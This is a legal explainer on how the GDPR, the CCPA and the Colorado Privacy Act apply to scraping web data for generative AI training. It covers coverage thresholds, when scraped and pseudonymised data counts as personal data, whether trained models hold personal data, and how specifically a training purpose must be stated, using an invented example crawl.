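# Privacy duties for AI training data under the GDPR, the CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act

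## What the three laws are and whom they bind

Generative AI models, which write text or make images on request, learn from very large collections of existing material. Developers take much of that material from the web, and it often includes information about people, such as names in news reports, usernames on forums and faces in photo albums. Information linked or linkable to an identifiable person is personal data, and in many places anyone who collects or uses it owes duties to that person.

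The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and the Colorado Privacy Act (the Colorado act) each limit what personal data an organisation may collect and what it may use the data for. They also require it to keep the data secure, and they set stricter terms for sensitive data, a general term for specially protected categories such as health. All three laws predate the AI models now in daily use, so regulators have had to work out how duties written largely with customer records in mind apply to a company that copies millions of web pages.

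### How a crawl becomes a training dataset

Scraping is the automated extraction and storage of content from websites. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe in detail how developers scrape, dividing the work into four steps.

An organisation first decides which sources to scrape and which to leave out. It may, for instance, skip any site that disallows crawlers in its robots.txt file (a short text file for automated visitors) or uses a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop machines, to control access. The scraper then fetches each page and copies the content to the organisation's own storage. This is easy when the text is directly in the page's code and harder when the page loads more as a visitor scrolls, since the scraper then has to imitate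 a human reader. Next, the organisation removes duplicates, stray code and data it does not need, and puts dates and numbers into one format. Finally, it discards low-quality content and stores the rest in a usable form.

Extracting, cleaning, structuring and storing personal data are all "processing", a term all three statutes use for almost anything done with data. The duties therefore begin when the scraper saves its first page containing personal data, perhaps months before anyone trains a model. Removing names during cleaning lowers the later risk, but the organisation has already collected them by then.

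The criteria also determine how much an organisation knows about its own dataset. A targeted crawl keeps to a stated set of addresses, such as all those ending in europa.eu. An untargeted crawl follows every link it finds, so it can start from a short list of addresses and reach a large portion of the internet, and the organisation may have little idea whose data it holds. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB acknowledges that it is "not obvious" how to do this with a dataset from an untargeted crawl, but says organisations must still do it.

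### The GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive. It has applied since May 2018, and amendments are pending. It protects individuals regardless of nationality or residence. It has no size threshold, so it binds a two-person start-up, a charity and a multinational alike once they process personal data. It does not apply to individuals who process personal data for purely personal or household reasons.

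Article 3 of the GDPR covers any organisation that processes personal data through an establishment in the EU, wherever its servers are. It also covers organisations with no EU establishment if their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. A developer in Texas that sells a chatbot to customers in Spain meets the offering test, and the training that produced the chatbot is arguably related to the offer. It is more doubtful that a single web crawl counts as monitoring, because the regulation's preamble describes monitoring in terms of tracking people online and profiling them.

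National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the EDPB issues guidance to help them apply it consistently. Under Article 83, an authority can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the basic principles, processing without a lawful ground or mishandling specially protected data. For breaches of Article 32, on security, the maximum fine is €10 million or 2%. People who suffer damage can also sue for compensation.

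### The CCPA

California's act dates from 2018 and was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States. In 2020 voters amended it through Proposition 24, which also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (the California privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* set out whom the act protects and binds. It protects California residents, including those temporarily out of the state, and it covers them as employees, job applicants and business contacts as well as customers. It binds for-profit businesses that collect residents' personal information (the act's term for personal data), decide why and how to process it, do business in California, and meet at least one of these thresholds:

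- gross revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding calendar year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households;
- deriving half or more of annual revenue from selling or sharing residents' personal information.

The CCPA can apply to a company that has no office in California. It generally does not cover non-profits or government agencies, so a charity that crawls the web and gives away the data it collects will usually have no duties under the act, but a company that downloads the same data may.

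The CCPA's 100,000-resident threshold counts people whose personal information a business "buys, sells, or shares", and the act defines sharing as passing information on for advertising that follows people from one service to another. Scraping is none of these, so a small developer that crawls the web for its own use can stay below all the thresholds, but it can cross one by buying a finished dataset. The distinction disappears for a company already covered by the act, because section 1798.140 of the California Civil Code, as reproduced by Prighter, defines "collect" as buying, gathering, obtaining, receiving or accessing personal information by any means.

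The state attorney general enforces the CCPA in court, and the agency enforces it through administrative fines. The maximum penalty has been $2,663 per violation since January 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Clym, a compliance vendor, gives a maximum of $7,988 for intentional violations and those involving minors under 16 in its guide *CCPA Penalties and Fines*, and expects the next inflation adjustment in January 2027. Because the maximum applies to each violation, a regulator that counted 100,000 residents as 100,000 violations could in theory seek $266.3 million. Clym counts only 14 settlements in all, seven led by the attorney general, six by the agency and one joint. Residents can sue only over certain data breaches, for $107 to $799 each per incident or their actual damages if greater.

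### The Colorado act

Colorado's legislature passed its act in 2021, and it took effect on 1 July 2023. The *Colorado Privacy Act* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2025) protects a narrower group than California's law. Its definition of "consumer" covers state residents acting in an individual or household context and excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context or applying for a job.

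The Colorado Privacy Act binds organisations that do business in Colorado, or that intentionally target commercial products or services at its residents, if they also meet a size test. An organisation meets the test if it controls or processes the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers in a calendar year. The threshold falls to 25,000 consumers if the organisation earns revenue, or gets a discount, from selling personal data. Scraped data counts because the test covers processing, whether or not the organisation bought the data. The act has no general exemption for non-profits.

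Amendments made in 2024 extended the act to smaller organisations for two kinds of data. Since July 2025 an organisation that holds any amount of biometric data, such as a facial template used for identification, has had to comply with the act for those data even if it meets neither size test. Since October 2025 the provisions on minors have applied to every organisation that does business in the state or targets its residents, whatever its size.

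The act also has a long list of exemptions, including medical records under federal health privacy law, employment records and most financial institutions. Its obligations also do not restrict an organisation's ability to conduct "internal research to improve, repair, or develop products, services, or technology". This could matter a good deal to AI developers, because training a model looks like developing a technology. But the processing must still be necessary, reasonable and proportionate to that research, the organisation may not use the data for purposes the act does not authorise, and it must prove that the exemption applies. The word "internal" also may not fit a model that the developer sells to the public. Relying on the clause as a general permission to scrape would therefore be a considerable risk.

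Only Colorado's attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the Colorado Privacy Act; individuals cannot sue under it. Until the end of 2024, these officials had to allow 60 days to fix any violation that could be fixed. In cases about minors' data, this requirement lasts until 31 December 2026. According to Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy Law Guide*, the remedies come from the older Colorado Consumer Protection Act. Section 6-1-112 of that act sets a civil penalty of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer as a separate violation.

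### Who is controller and who is processor

All three laws put their main duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The GDPR and the Colorado act call this party the controller, and the CCPA's nearest equivalent is the "business". A processor handles the data on a controller's instructions, and the CCPA calls it a "service provider" or "contractor". Under the GDPR and the Colorado act, whether a party is a controller or a processor depends on who in fact makes the decisions, even if the contract labels the parties differently.

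A developer that scrapes data for its own model is the controller, since it chooses both the purpose and the sources. If it hires a scraping firm, the European Data Protection Board would generally treat the developer as controller and the firm as processor, provided that the firm builds the dataset on documented instructions about sources and categories of data. California's law has a similar result, because its definition of a "business" includes a company on whose behalf somebody else collects the information. Under the Colorado act, a firm that departs from its instructions, or was never limited by any, is itself a controller for that processing.

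A contract to hire a scraper must also include specific terms. In Colorado, it must set out the instructions, the type of data and the duration, and must provide for audits and for the deletion or return of the data at the end. In California, the contractor must agree not to sell the information, not to use it outside the contract and, with some exceptions, not to combine it with information from other clients. That last term is a problem for a scraping firm that wants to crawl the web once and serve many customers from a single store.

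When a developer reuses a finished dataset, the scraper and the developer are in principle separate controllers, each responsible only for its own processing. The EDPB requires a lawful ground for reuse as much as for scraping. The Colorado Privacy Act divides responsibility similarly. A recipient does not violate the act merely because its supplier did, and a supplier that complied with the act is not liable for a recipient's violation unless it knew, when it handed over the data, that the recipient intended one.

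Two organisations may also be joint controllers. In the EDPB's example, they decide together to build a model and agree on the collection criteria, then one scrapes the data and the other trains the model. Both are responsible for both activities. The guidelines do not cover data brokers who scrape only to supply others, though the GDPR applies to them too.

### The duties side by side

The table below quotes the central provisions. The Colorado wording comes from *Duties of controllers* in the Colorado Revised Statutes. The California wording comes from sections 1798.100 and 1798.121. Section 1798.100 is quoted from *California Consumer Privacy Act*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's copy of the statute.

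| Duty | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" (Art. 5) | no new use "incompatible with the disclosed purpose" without notice (1798.100) | "specify the express purposes" (6-1-1308(2)) |
| Minimisation | "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" (Art. 5) | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" (1798.100) | "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is reasonably necessary" (6-1-1308(3)) |
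| Security | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" (Art. 32) | "reasonable security procedures and practices" (1798.100) | "reasonable measures to secure personal data" (6-1-1308(5)) |
| Sensitive data | processing "shall be prohibited", with listed exceptions (Art. 9) | consumer may direct a business to "limit its use" (1798.121) | no processing "without first obtaining the consumer's consent" (6-1-1308(7)) |

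The three laws have similar enough rules on data minimisation, security and the purposes for which data is used that one careful procedure could meet many of their requirements. Their rules on sensitive data differ. The GDPR prohibits its use by default, Colorado requires prior consent, and California gives people a right to object.

The GDPR forbids all processing of personal data, sensitive or not, unless the controller can point to one of six lawful grounds in Article 6. A developer must identify its ground before it starts scraping, and if none fits, the scraping is unlawful regardless of security or dataset size. The two US laws instead allow an organisation to collect personal data by default, so long as it gives notice, keeps within its stated purposes, takes no more than it needs and honours requests to opt out. Both also exclude publicly available information from their definitions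 of personal data, whereas the GDPR does not.

Neither the CCPA nor the Colorado Privacy Act has an opt-out specifically for AI training. Californians can refuse the sale of their information and its sharing for advertising. Coloradans can refuse targeted advertising, the sale of their information, and profiling that feeds into decisions with serious effects, such as those on loans or jobs.

The contrast has limits. Colorado requires consent for processing sensitive data, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a business to get consent for any purpose that consumers would not reasonably expect and that is incompatible with the context of collection. People who have never heard of a developer may well not expect it to train a model on their words, so California permits less than the statute alone suggests.

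### Which texts are current

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted version 1.0 of its draft guidelines on scraping on 7 July 2026 and took comments from 8 July to 30 October. In mid-November, its consultation page still offered only that version. The draft is good evidence of how European regulators think, but the final wording may differ.

California's current regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and breaching them breaches the CCPA itself. Some of their duties start later. Businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The Colorado attorney general last amended the Colorado Privacy Act rules (4 CCR 904-3) in late 2025. Colorado's separate law on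 automated decisions, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027.

Congress could expressly pre-empt both state laws by passing a federal privacy statute. In September 2026 there was no sign of this, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Laws & Regulations* page listed the 2026 regulations as in effect and five further topics under preliminary study.

### The example dataset

The example dataset is invented. It is a crawl of 10 million public web pages on which a company, also invented, wants to train a generative model. The crawler started from a list of news sites and forums and followed the links it found, so the company's staff have looked at no more than a sample. The pages include:

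- a local news report that names a town councillor;
- a forum where patients discuss their illnesses under usernames;
- an open photo album with recognisable faces;
- the page of a school club;
- a people-search directory, which lists private individuals with their contact details, one page for each of a million American adults.

Residents of the EU, California and Colorado all appear somewhere in the crawl.

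The GDPR very probably applies to a Texas company that has revenue of $10 million a year and sells its products across the United States and in the EU. The company offers services to people in the EU, and its size is irrelevant.

The company's revenue is too low to bring it under the CCPA, so coverage depends on whether it buys, sells or shares personal information on 100,000 California residents. About one American in nine lives in California, so the directory would list roughly 116,000 Californians if its entries are spread evenly. If the company scraped the pages itself, it has bought nothing and the CCPA does not bind it. If it paid another firm for the same 10 million pages, the directory alone would meet the threshold, assuming its entries count as personal information.

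Colorado's test includes scraped data, but the state has under 2% of the US population, so the directory would hold only about 17,500 Coloradans. To meet the test, the other nine million pages would have to supply more than 80,000 others. The photo album could bring the company under the act much more easily. If the company turns the faces into templates that can identify people, one Coloradan's face is enough for the act to cover those templates, though not the rest of the crawl. Even if the town is in Colorado, the act may not protect the councillor, because the news report describes the councillor at work.

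## Deciding whether scraped data counts as personal data

An organisation bound by one of the three laws has to work out which parts of its crawl that law covers. That depends on what the law counts as personal data, and above all on how it treats information that anyone can read online.

### Published data under the GDPR

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a human being whom somebody has identified or could identify. The definition makes no exception for published information, so a name on a public web page is still personal data. The European Data Protection Board regards public registers, news sites, social media, forums and blogs as likely to contain personal data. Publication can matter later, for example when an organisation weighs what people expect to happen to their posts.

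Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. If either condition is not met, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

Information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose it is used for, or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through purpose when a tax office uses it to set the owner's bill. A taxi firm's log of its cars' positions can relate to the drivers through its effect, because it shows when each driver takes a break, even if the firm keeps it only to plan routes.

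A person can be identified without a name. To the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. In its example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both. A username on a patient forum also distinguishes one person from the others. It links everything that patient has written over the years, and a reader can reply to them or pester them without learning their real name.

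A person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB excludes means that are impossible, that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or that the law effectively prohibits. It warns organisations against relying on a lack of motive to identify people, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. The exclusions help a scraper very little, because much of the extra information needed to identify a person on one web page is on other web pages, and the board expects AI agents to cut the time it takes to find and combine it.

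Most crawls mix pages about people with other material, such as recipes and manuals. The GDPR applies only to the personal data in the mixture. But an untargeted crawl does not separate personal from non-personal data, and the EDPB would treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless the organisation handles the two separately.

### What the two US laws leave out

Both US laws exclude "publicly available information" from personal data, but each defines the term specifically, and the definition does not cover everything on the open web. Information outside the definition remains personal data however easy it is to find. The California wording below comes from section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025). The Colorado wording comes from the Colorado Revised Statutes and from Rule 2.02 in the Colorado Department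 of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*.

| Limb | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|
| Government records | Information lawfully available from federal, state or local records | The same |
| Made public by the person | Information the business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made public | The same, but Rule 2.02 requires that the person did so intentionally or under federal or state law |
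| Media | Information from "widely distributed media" | No separate limb; Rule 2.02 gives telephone books, broadcasts and news publications as examples |
| Disclosure by somebody else | Information from a person to whom the consumer disclosed it, unless the consumer restricted the audience | None |
| Public concern | Lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern | None |
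| Exceptions, which stay protected | Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge | Biometric data; genetic information; nonconsensual intimate images known to the controller; data obtained or processed in breach of two criminal statutes |

Government records, such as property, court and voting records, are the easiest case. California's act at first did not exclude these records from personal data if a business used them for a purpose incompatible with the government's own. The legislature dropped that condition in 2019, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to narrow the exclusion. Under the act, a developer can therefore train on a court register without considering why the court published it.

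The CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act both exclude information that an organisation has a reasonable basis to believe people have made public themselves, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not bring the information under either law. It is less clear what a company can claim to believe about pages that none of its staff have seen. A developer that limits its crawl to open blogs has a reason to believe that people published their own information, but one whose crawler followed every link knows only that the pages loaded, and those pages may include details that somebody posted about another person without asking.

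Colorado's examples rest on a broad idea of intention. Rule 2.02 lists news publications among the places where a person may have made information public, though people seldom choose to appear in a local newspaper. It also lists what others see of a person in a public place. California's act does not define "widely distributed media". A national newspaper surely qualifies and a forum with forty members surely does not, but much of the web is harder to classify.

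Only California has the disclosure limb, which is the widest. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Consumer Reports said that it arguably covers anything a person has told any single company without forbidding the company to pass it on. On that reading, the exception could leave the act with little effect. Business groups answered that the limb protects ordinary things, such as a professional association's public member directory or an event's list of speakers, and that the First Amendment protects the use of information once it is lawfully public. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling doctors' prescribing data to drug marketers. The committee thought the case had little bearing because that law had singled out particular speakers and messages, and the bill before it did not.

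The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) would have deleted the disclosure limb and the words "reasonable basis to believe", but a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so it did not change the law. *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026) recommended, on behalf of the California privacy agency's staff, that the agency's board support the bill, partly because of the mass scraping of online data. Staff at the enforcing agency regard the disclosure limb as a loophole and are unlikely to interpret it generously for developers, but their wish to delete it is also some evidence that the current wording is broad.

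The exceptions in the last row matter most for pictures and voices. A scraper almost never tells people that it has copied their pages, so the CCPA will nearly always cover any biometric information it gathers. Colorado protects biometric data whether or not the person knew it was collected. The two criminal statutes in Colorado's exceptions concern posting private images to harass someone and invading a person's privacy. The Colorado Department of Law's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) rewrote the biometric definitions but did not change the list of exceptions. Neither state has a general exception for health information, so a diagnosis that someone posts publicly about themselves falls outside both US definitions of personal data, but the GDPR still covers it.

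### A friend's post, a login wall and a leaked file

The hard cases turn on who made the information public, and for whom.

If someone writes on an open forum that a named friend has lost her job, the post is the friend's personal data under the GDPR, and the author's too if the author is identifiable. In Colorado, the friend has not made anything public, so the post remains her personal data unless another of the rule's examples fits. In California, the result depends on how the author knew, which a crawler cannot determine. If the friend told the author and set no limit on who else could hear, the CCPA's exclusion for information a consumer has disclosed may cover the post. If the author heard it from a colleague, the friend never disclosed it to the author, and the developer has to argue that the forum is widely distributed media.

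A login wall does not affect whether the GDPR applies, though the European Data Protection Board lists collecting only freely accessible data among the measures that can help a scraper justify its crawl. Under the US laws, a login wall is evidence of who can see the information. Someone who shares a post with approved friends has restricted it to a specific audience, so the post falls outside both the disclosure limb of California's exclusion for publicly available information and the example of open websites in Colorado's Rule 2.02. The answer is less clear when the site itself requires a login but gives an account to anyone who asks, because a developer could argue that the site is effectively open to the general public. However, even the business groups opposing SB 435 told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that restrictions set by website operators, as well as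 by consumers, keep information out of the exclusion. The cautious course is to treat everything behind a login as personal data.

A hacked customer list is personal data under the GDPR. It also falls outside the main US exclusions for public information, which cover only information "lawfully" available, although a developer that reasonably believed the customers had published the list could still rely on that belief. California also excludes information made public by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience, and this exclusion lacks the word "lawfully". If a clinic's employee posts a patient list, the patients did disclose the information to the clinic, and few of them will have explicitly told it to keep the list private. A court could well hold that speaking to a doctor itself restricts the audience, but the text does not settle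 the point. The exclusion for matters of public concern would rarely cover such a file, because although a scraper may lawfully obtain what somebody else stole, the illnesses of private individuals are hardly a public matter.

### Anonymised, de-identified and pseudonymised data

A developer that cannot rely on the data having been published may try to change the data instead. Anonymised data no longer relates to an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to it. The equivalent term in the two US laws is "de-identified data". Pseudonymised data has had its direct identifiers replaced, usually by codes, so identifying the person requires extra information. Whether pseudonymised data is still personal data was long disputed and now depends on who holds it.

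The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors in a compensation procedure. It replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the key, and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside.

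The court held that pseudonymised data may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* notes that this departs from the common assumption that data stayed personal for everybody as long as anybody held the key. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the comments were personal data for the SRB at that point, regardless of whether they were later personal data for Deloitte.

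The EDPB bases its draft guidelines on this ruling. If a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, the institute judges for itself whether it could identify the patients. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf, the agency has to adopt the retailer's view, and the records are personal data for both. If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to a third party that may be able to identify people, the data becomes personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the recipient.

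To test whether data is anonymous, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same individual held elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Data that meets all three criteria is safe to treat as anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation must check whether the failure lets anybody single out a person. It may run the test separately for each party that could get hold of the data, which is the legal standard, or assume that whatever one party could do, all of them could. The second approach is simpler and errs towards treating data as personal.

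Scraped text is unlikely to pass this test. If a developer replaces every username from the patients' forum with a random code, anyone who pastes a distinctive sentence into a search engine may still find the original post, with the username beside it. The EDPB thinks the linkage criterion is likely to be met when the information "has not been recorded elsewhere", but a scraped page has by definition been recorded elsewhere, at least until the site takes it down. *EDPS v SRB* is therefore much more useful to a developer that licenses coded hospital notes from a closed archive than to one that codes the names in its own crawl, because the key to those codes is in effect on the open web.

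Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so the developer needs a lawful ground for it. The EDPB considers that anonymised data becomes personal again if new techniques or a data leak later make identification likely, and it recommends periodic checks.

Under both US laws, data counts as de-identified only if it meets a standard and the business holding it meets certain conditions. The standard in the Colorado Revised Statutes is that the data cannot reasonably be used to infer information about an identifiable individual, or be linked to one. The controller must also take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the data with an individual, commit publicly to keep the data de-identified and not to re-identify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same terms. California's conditions are nearly identical, except that they extend to households and let a business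 attempt re-identification to check its own methods.

The contract condition is awkward for open datasets, because a developer that posts a cleaned crawl for anyone to download has not bound its recipients unless the licence does so. The EDPB gives contracts less weight, accepting a contractual ban on re-identification only as a supplement to technical measures and not as equivalent to a legal prohibition. Pseudonymising data alone does not exempt it from the CCPA, because the act's definition of personal information excludes de-identified and aggregate information but not pseudonymised information.

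European legislators may soon write part of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed changing the definition of personal data, but the EDPB "advised quite strongly against" this, its deputy head of secretariat, Gwendal Le Grand, said, according to White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's position keeps the definition unchanged and adds an Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. Passing the data to someone who can identify the person would again count as processing personal data, and processors would always remain under the GDPR. The Council still has to negotiate with Parliament and the Commission,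 so a developer cannot yet rely on Article 25a.

### Whether a trained model holds personal data

A model is a file of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Although it contains no list of names, a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, which is known as memorisation. If a model holds personal data, then giving a customer a copy discloses that data, and a person's deletion request may cover the model as well as the dataset.

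The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data. Developers break text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and training records mathematical relations among them. A single token refers to nobody, and the authority did not accept that a model's occasional reproduction of a training passage showed that the model stored the passage as personal data. It also thought that extracting such passages would usually take disproportionate effort. On this view, people have no right to correction of the model itself, but they keep their rights over a system's inputs and outputs. Training on personal data must still comply with the GDPR, but unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

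The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood of a user obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer therefore needs evidence, such as the results of attacks on its own model, before it can call the model anonymous.

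The disagreement is over whether to look at how a model stores information or at what people can get out of it. The Hamburg argument describes the storage fairly, but the same reasoning would seem to exclude compressed or encrypted files, which contain no readable names either. Nobody doubts that a compressed customer list holds personal data. The argument's claim about the effort needed to extract data is stronger, and testing can check it for each model. Developers should plan around the EDPB's opinion because it is later and comes from the body in which the national authorities sit together.

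The draft anonymisation guidelines add a way to tell memorisation from a good guess. Suppose a model names the employer of a man called John Smith. The EDPB would compare it with a model trained on the same data without anything about him. If the second model answers as well, perhaps because most people in his town work at one factory, the answer came from general patterns and reveals nothing about whether his data is in the model. If only the first model can answer, that model relates to him. Retraining a large model for each person who asks is impractical. Where the comparison is impossible, the draft lets an organisation show instead that the same conclusion could have come from general knowledge or information about the population at large.

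The California Legislature answered the question in *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which added a list of the formats in which personal information can exist, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, compared text-generating systems to data compression and warned that a business could otherwise use a language model to compress personal information.

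On its face, the CCPA's test is stricter than the EDPB's, since "capable" sets no minimum likelihood and a single successful prompt might be enough. But the bill added formats to the definition of personal information and left the exclusions in place. A model that can repeat only what people posted openly about themselves is not outputting personal information under the act, so the dispute over publicly available information also applies to models. Colorado has no equivalent provision. Its definition covers information "linked or reasonably linkable" to a person regardless of format, which leaves room to argue that a model that can output a private telephone number holds personal data.

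### The example dataset

The table applies these definitions to the five kinds of page in the example dataset. "Outside" means the information is not personal data under that law.

| Page | GDPR | CCPA | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report naming a town councillor | Personal data | Outside, if the news site counts as widely distributed media; probably also a matter of public concern | Probably outside: Rule 2.02 lists news publications |
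| Patients' forum | Personal data: a username distinguishes its user | Outside for what patients openly post about themselves; unclear for posts about others | Outside for patients' own open posts; personal data for posts about others |
| Open photo album | Personal data: the faces are recognisable | Outside for the owner's own pictures of themselves; unclear for other people in them; face templates made without people's knowledge are personal information | Outside for the owner's own pictures of themselves; doubtful for others, unless someone saw them in a public place; face templates used for identification are personal data |
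| School club page | Personal data if it names or shows people | Unclear: it depends on whether families restricted what the school could publish | Personal data, unless the page counts as a government record or the families chose to publish it |
| People-search directory | Personal data | Outside for details from government records; the rest depends on who disclosed them and how | Outside for details from government records or telephone books; much of the rest is personal data |

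Whether the GDPR applies depends on the company's location as well as the kind of data described in the GDPR column. If the Texas company has no establishment in the EU, Article 3 applies the GDPR only to its processing of data about people who are in the EU. Most entries in the directory concern Americans living in America, so the GDPR would not cover them unless the company trained the model through an office in Dublin.

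The US exclusions apply to each piece of information separately, not to whole pages or people. A directory entry may combine an address from a property register, which is outside both laws, with a mobile number from a shop's customer list, which Colorado's law protects but California's may not. A company relying on the exclusions therefore has to know where each detail came from, which a scraped directory rarely shows.

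The exclusions can also decide whether the CCPA applies to the company. If the company bought the crawl, the directory's roughly 116,000 Californians would put it over the 100,000 threshold, but only people whose personal information it bought count. If the entries for more than 16,000 of them, about one in seven, contain only publicly available information, the directory alone no longer meets the threshold. The company would then have to count Californians on the other nine million pages to see whether it meets the threshold. The directory held only about 17,500 Colorado residents, already well below that state's 100,000 threshold, and the exclusions lower the count further. The face templates remain covered in Colorado because Rule 2.02 keeps biometric data protected and the Colorado act covers any amount of it.

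## Stating the purpose and testing whether training fits it

Once an organisation knows which parts of its crawl are personal data, it must state why it wants them, and all three laws measure its later decisions against that statement. CNIL, the French data protection authority, says in its AI development guidance that the purpose determines what the organisation must tell people, which data it may select and how long it may keep them. If the purpose is vague, almost any data seems relevant and those limits stop working.

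### How specific the purpose must be

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. CNIL takes "specified" to mean that the controller defines the purpose at the start of the project, "explicit" to mean that people can know and understand it, and "legitimate" to mean that it fits the organisation's own tasks. The European Data Protection Board adds that the purpose of a crawl must be lawful, and refers to a joint statement of February 2026 on AI-generated images, including intimate pictures of real people made without their consent.

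The requirement is easy to meet when a developer knows what its system will do. In one of CNIL's examples, an organisation collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures how busy the trains are. The purpose of the training follows from that use, so if the use is specific and legitimate, the training purpose is too. The organisation must still check separately that the training and the later use each have a lawful ground, notice and retention periods.

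For a general-purpose model, CNIL accepts a purpose only if it names both the type of system and the capabilities that the developer can reasonably foresee. CNIL rejects "development of a generative AI model" because it lists no capabilities, and developing "a model to identify a person's age" because it names no type of system. One purpose it accepts is developing a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and computer code, and translate, summarise, correct and classify text. CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that the statement mention the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions the design rules out, and the conditions of use, such as an open-source release or a paid online service.

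The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells national authorities to expect "a certain degree of detail" from developers. Even a developer that has not settled on a use should already know some of the context, such as whether it will keep the model or sell it, and whether it is doing research or business. The board's 2026 draft on scraping recommends that the developer of a general-purpose model state whether its objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. This advice appears in the part on legitimate interest, where the board distinguishes an interest, the broader benefit an organisation seeks, from a purpose. A developer has little reason not to put both in one statement.

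Scientific research gets more latitude in stating its purpose, since researchers often cannot say at the start exactly what they are looking for. But to qualify, a private company without public funding must in principle meet all five of CNIL's criteria: new results, original ideas, an uncertain outcome, a systematic method, and findings that others can reproduce or transfer. A company that keeps its training methods secret will struggle to meet the last criterion.

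California's statute limits a business's use of personal information to the purposes for which it was collected, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Troutman Pepper's *Data Minimization Under the CCPA* (2024) traces this rule to the 2020 amendments. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency added examples of how businesses that must write risk assessments can describe a purpose in non-generic terms. It also removed its definition of artificial intelligence from the regulations, explaining that the CCPA may apply to personal information processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not". Training is therefore not exempt from the regulation on purposes just because the regulation does not mention it.

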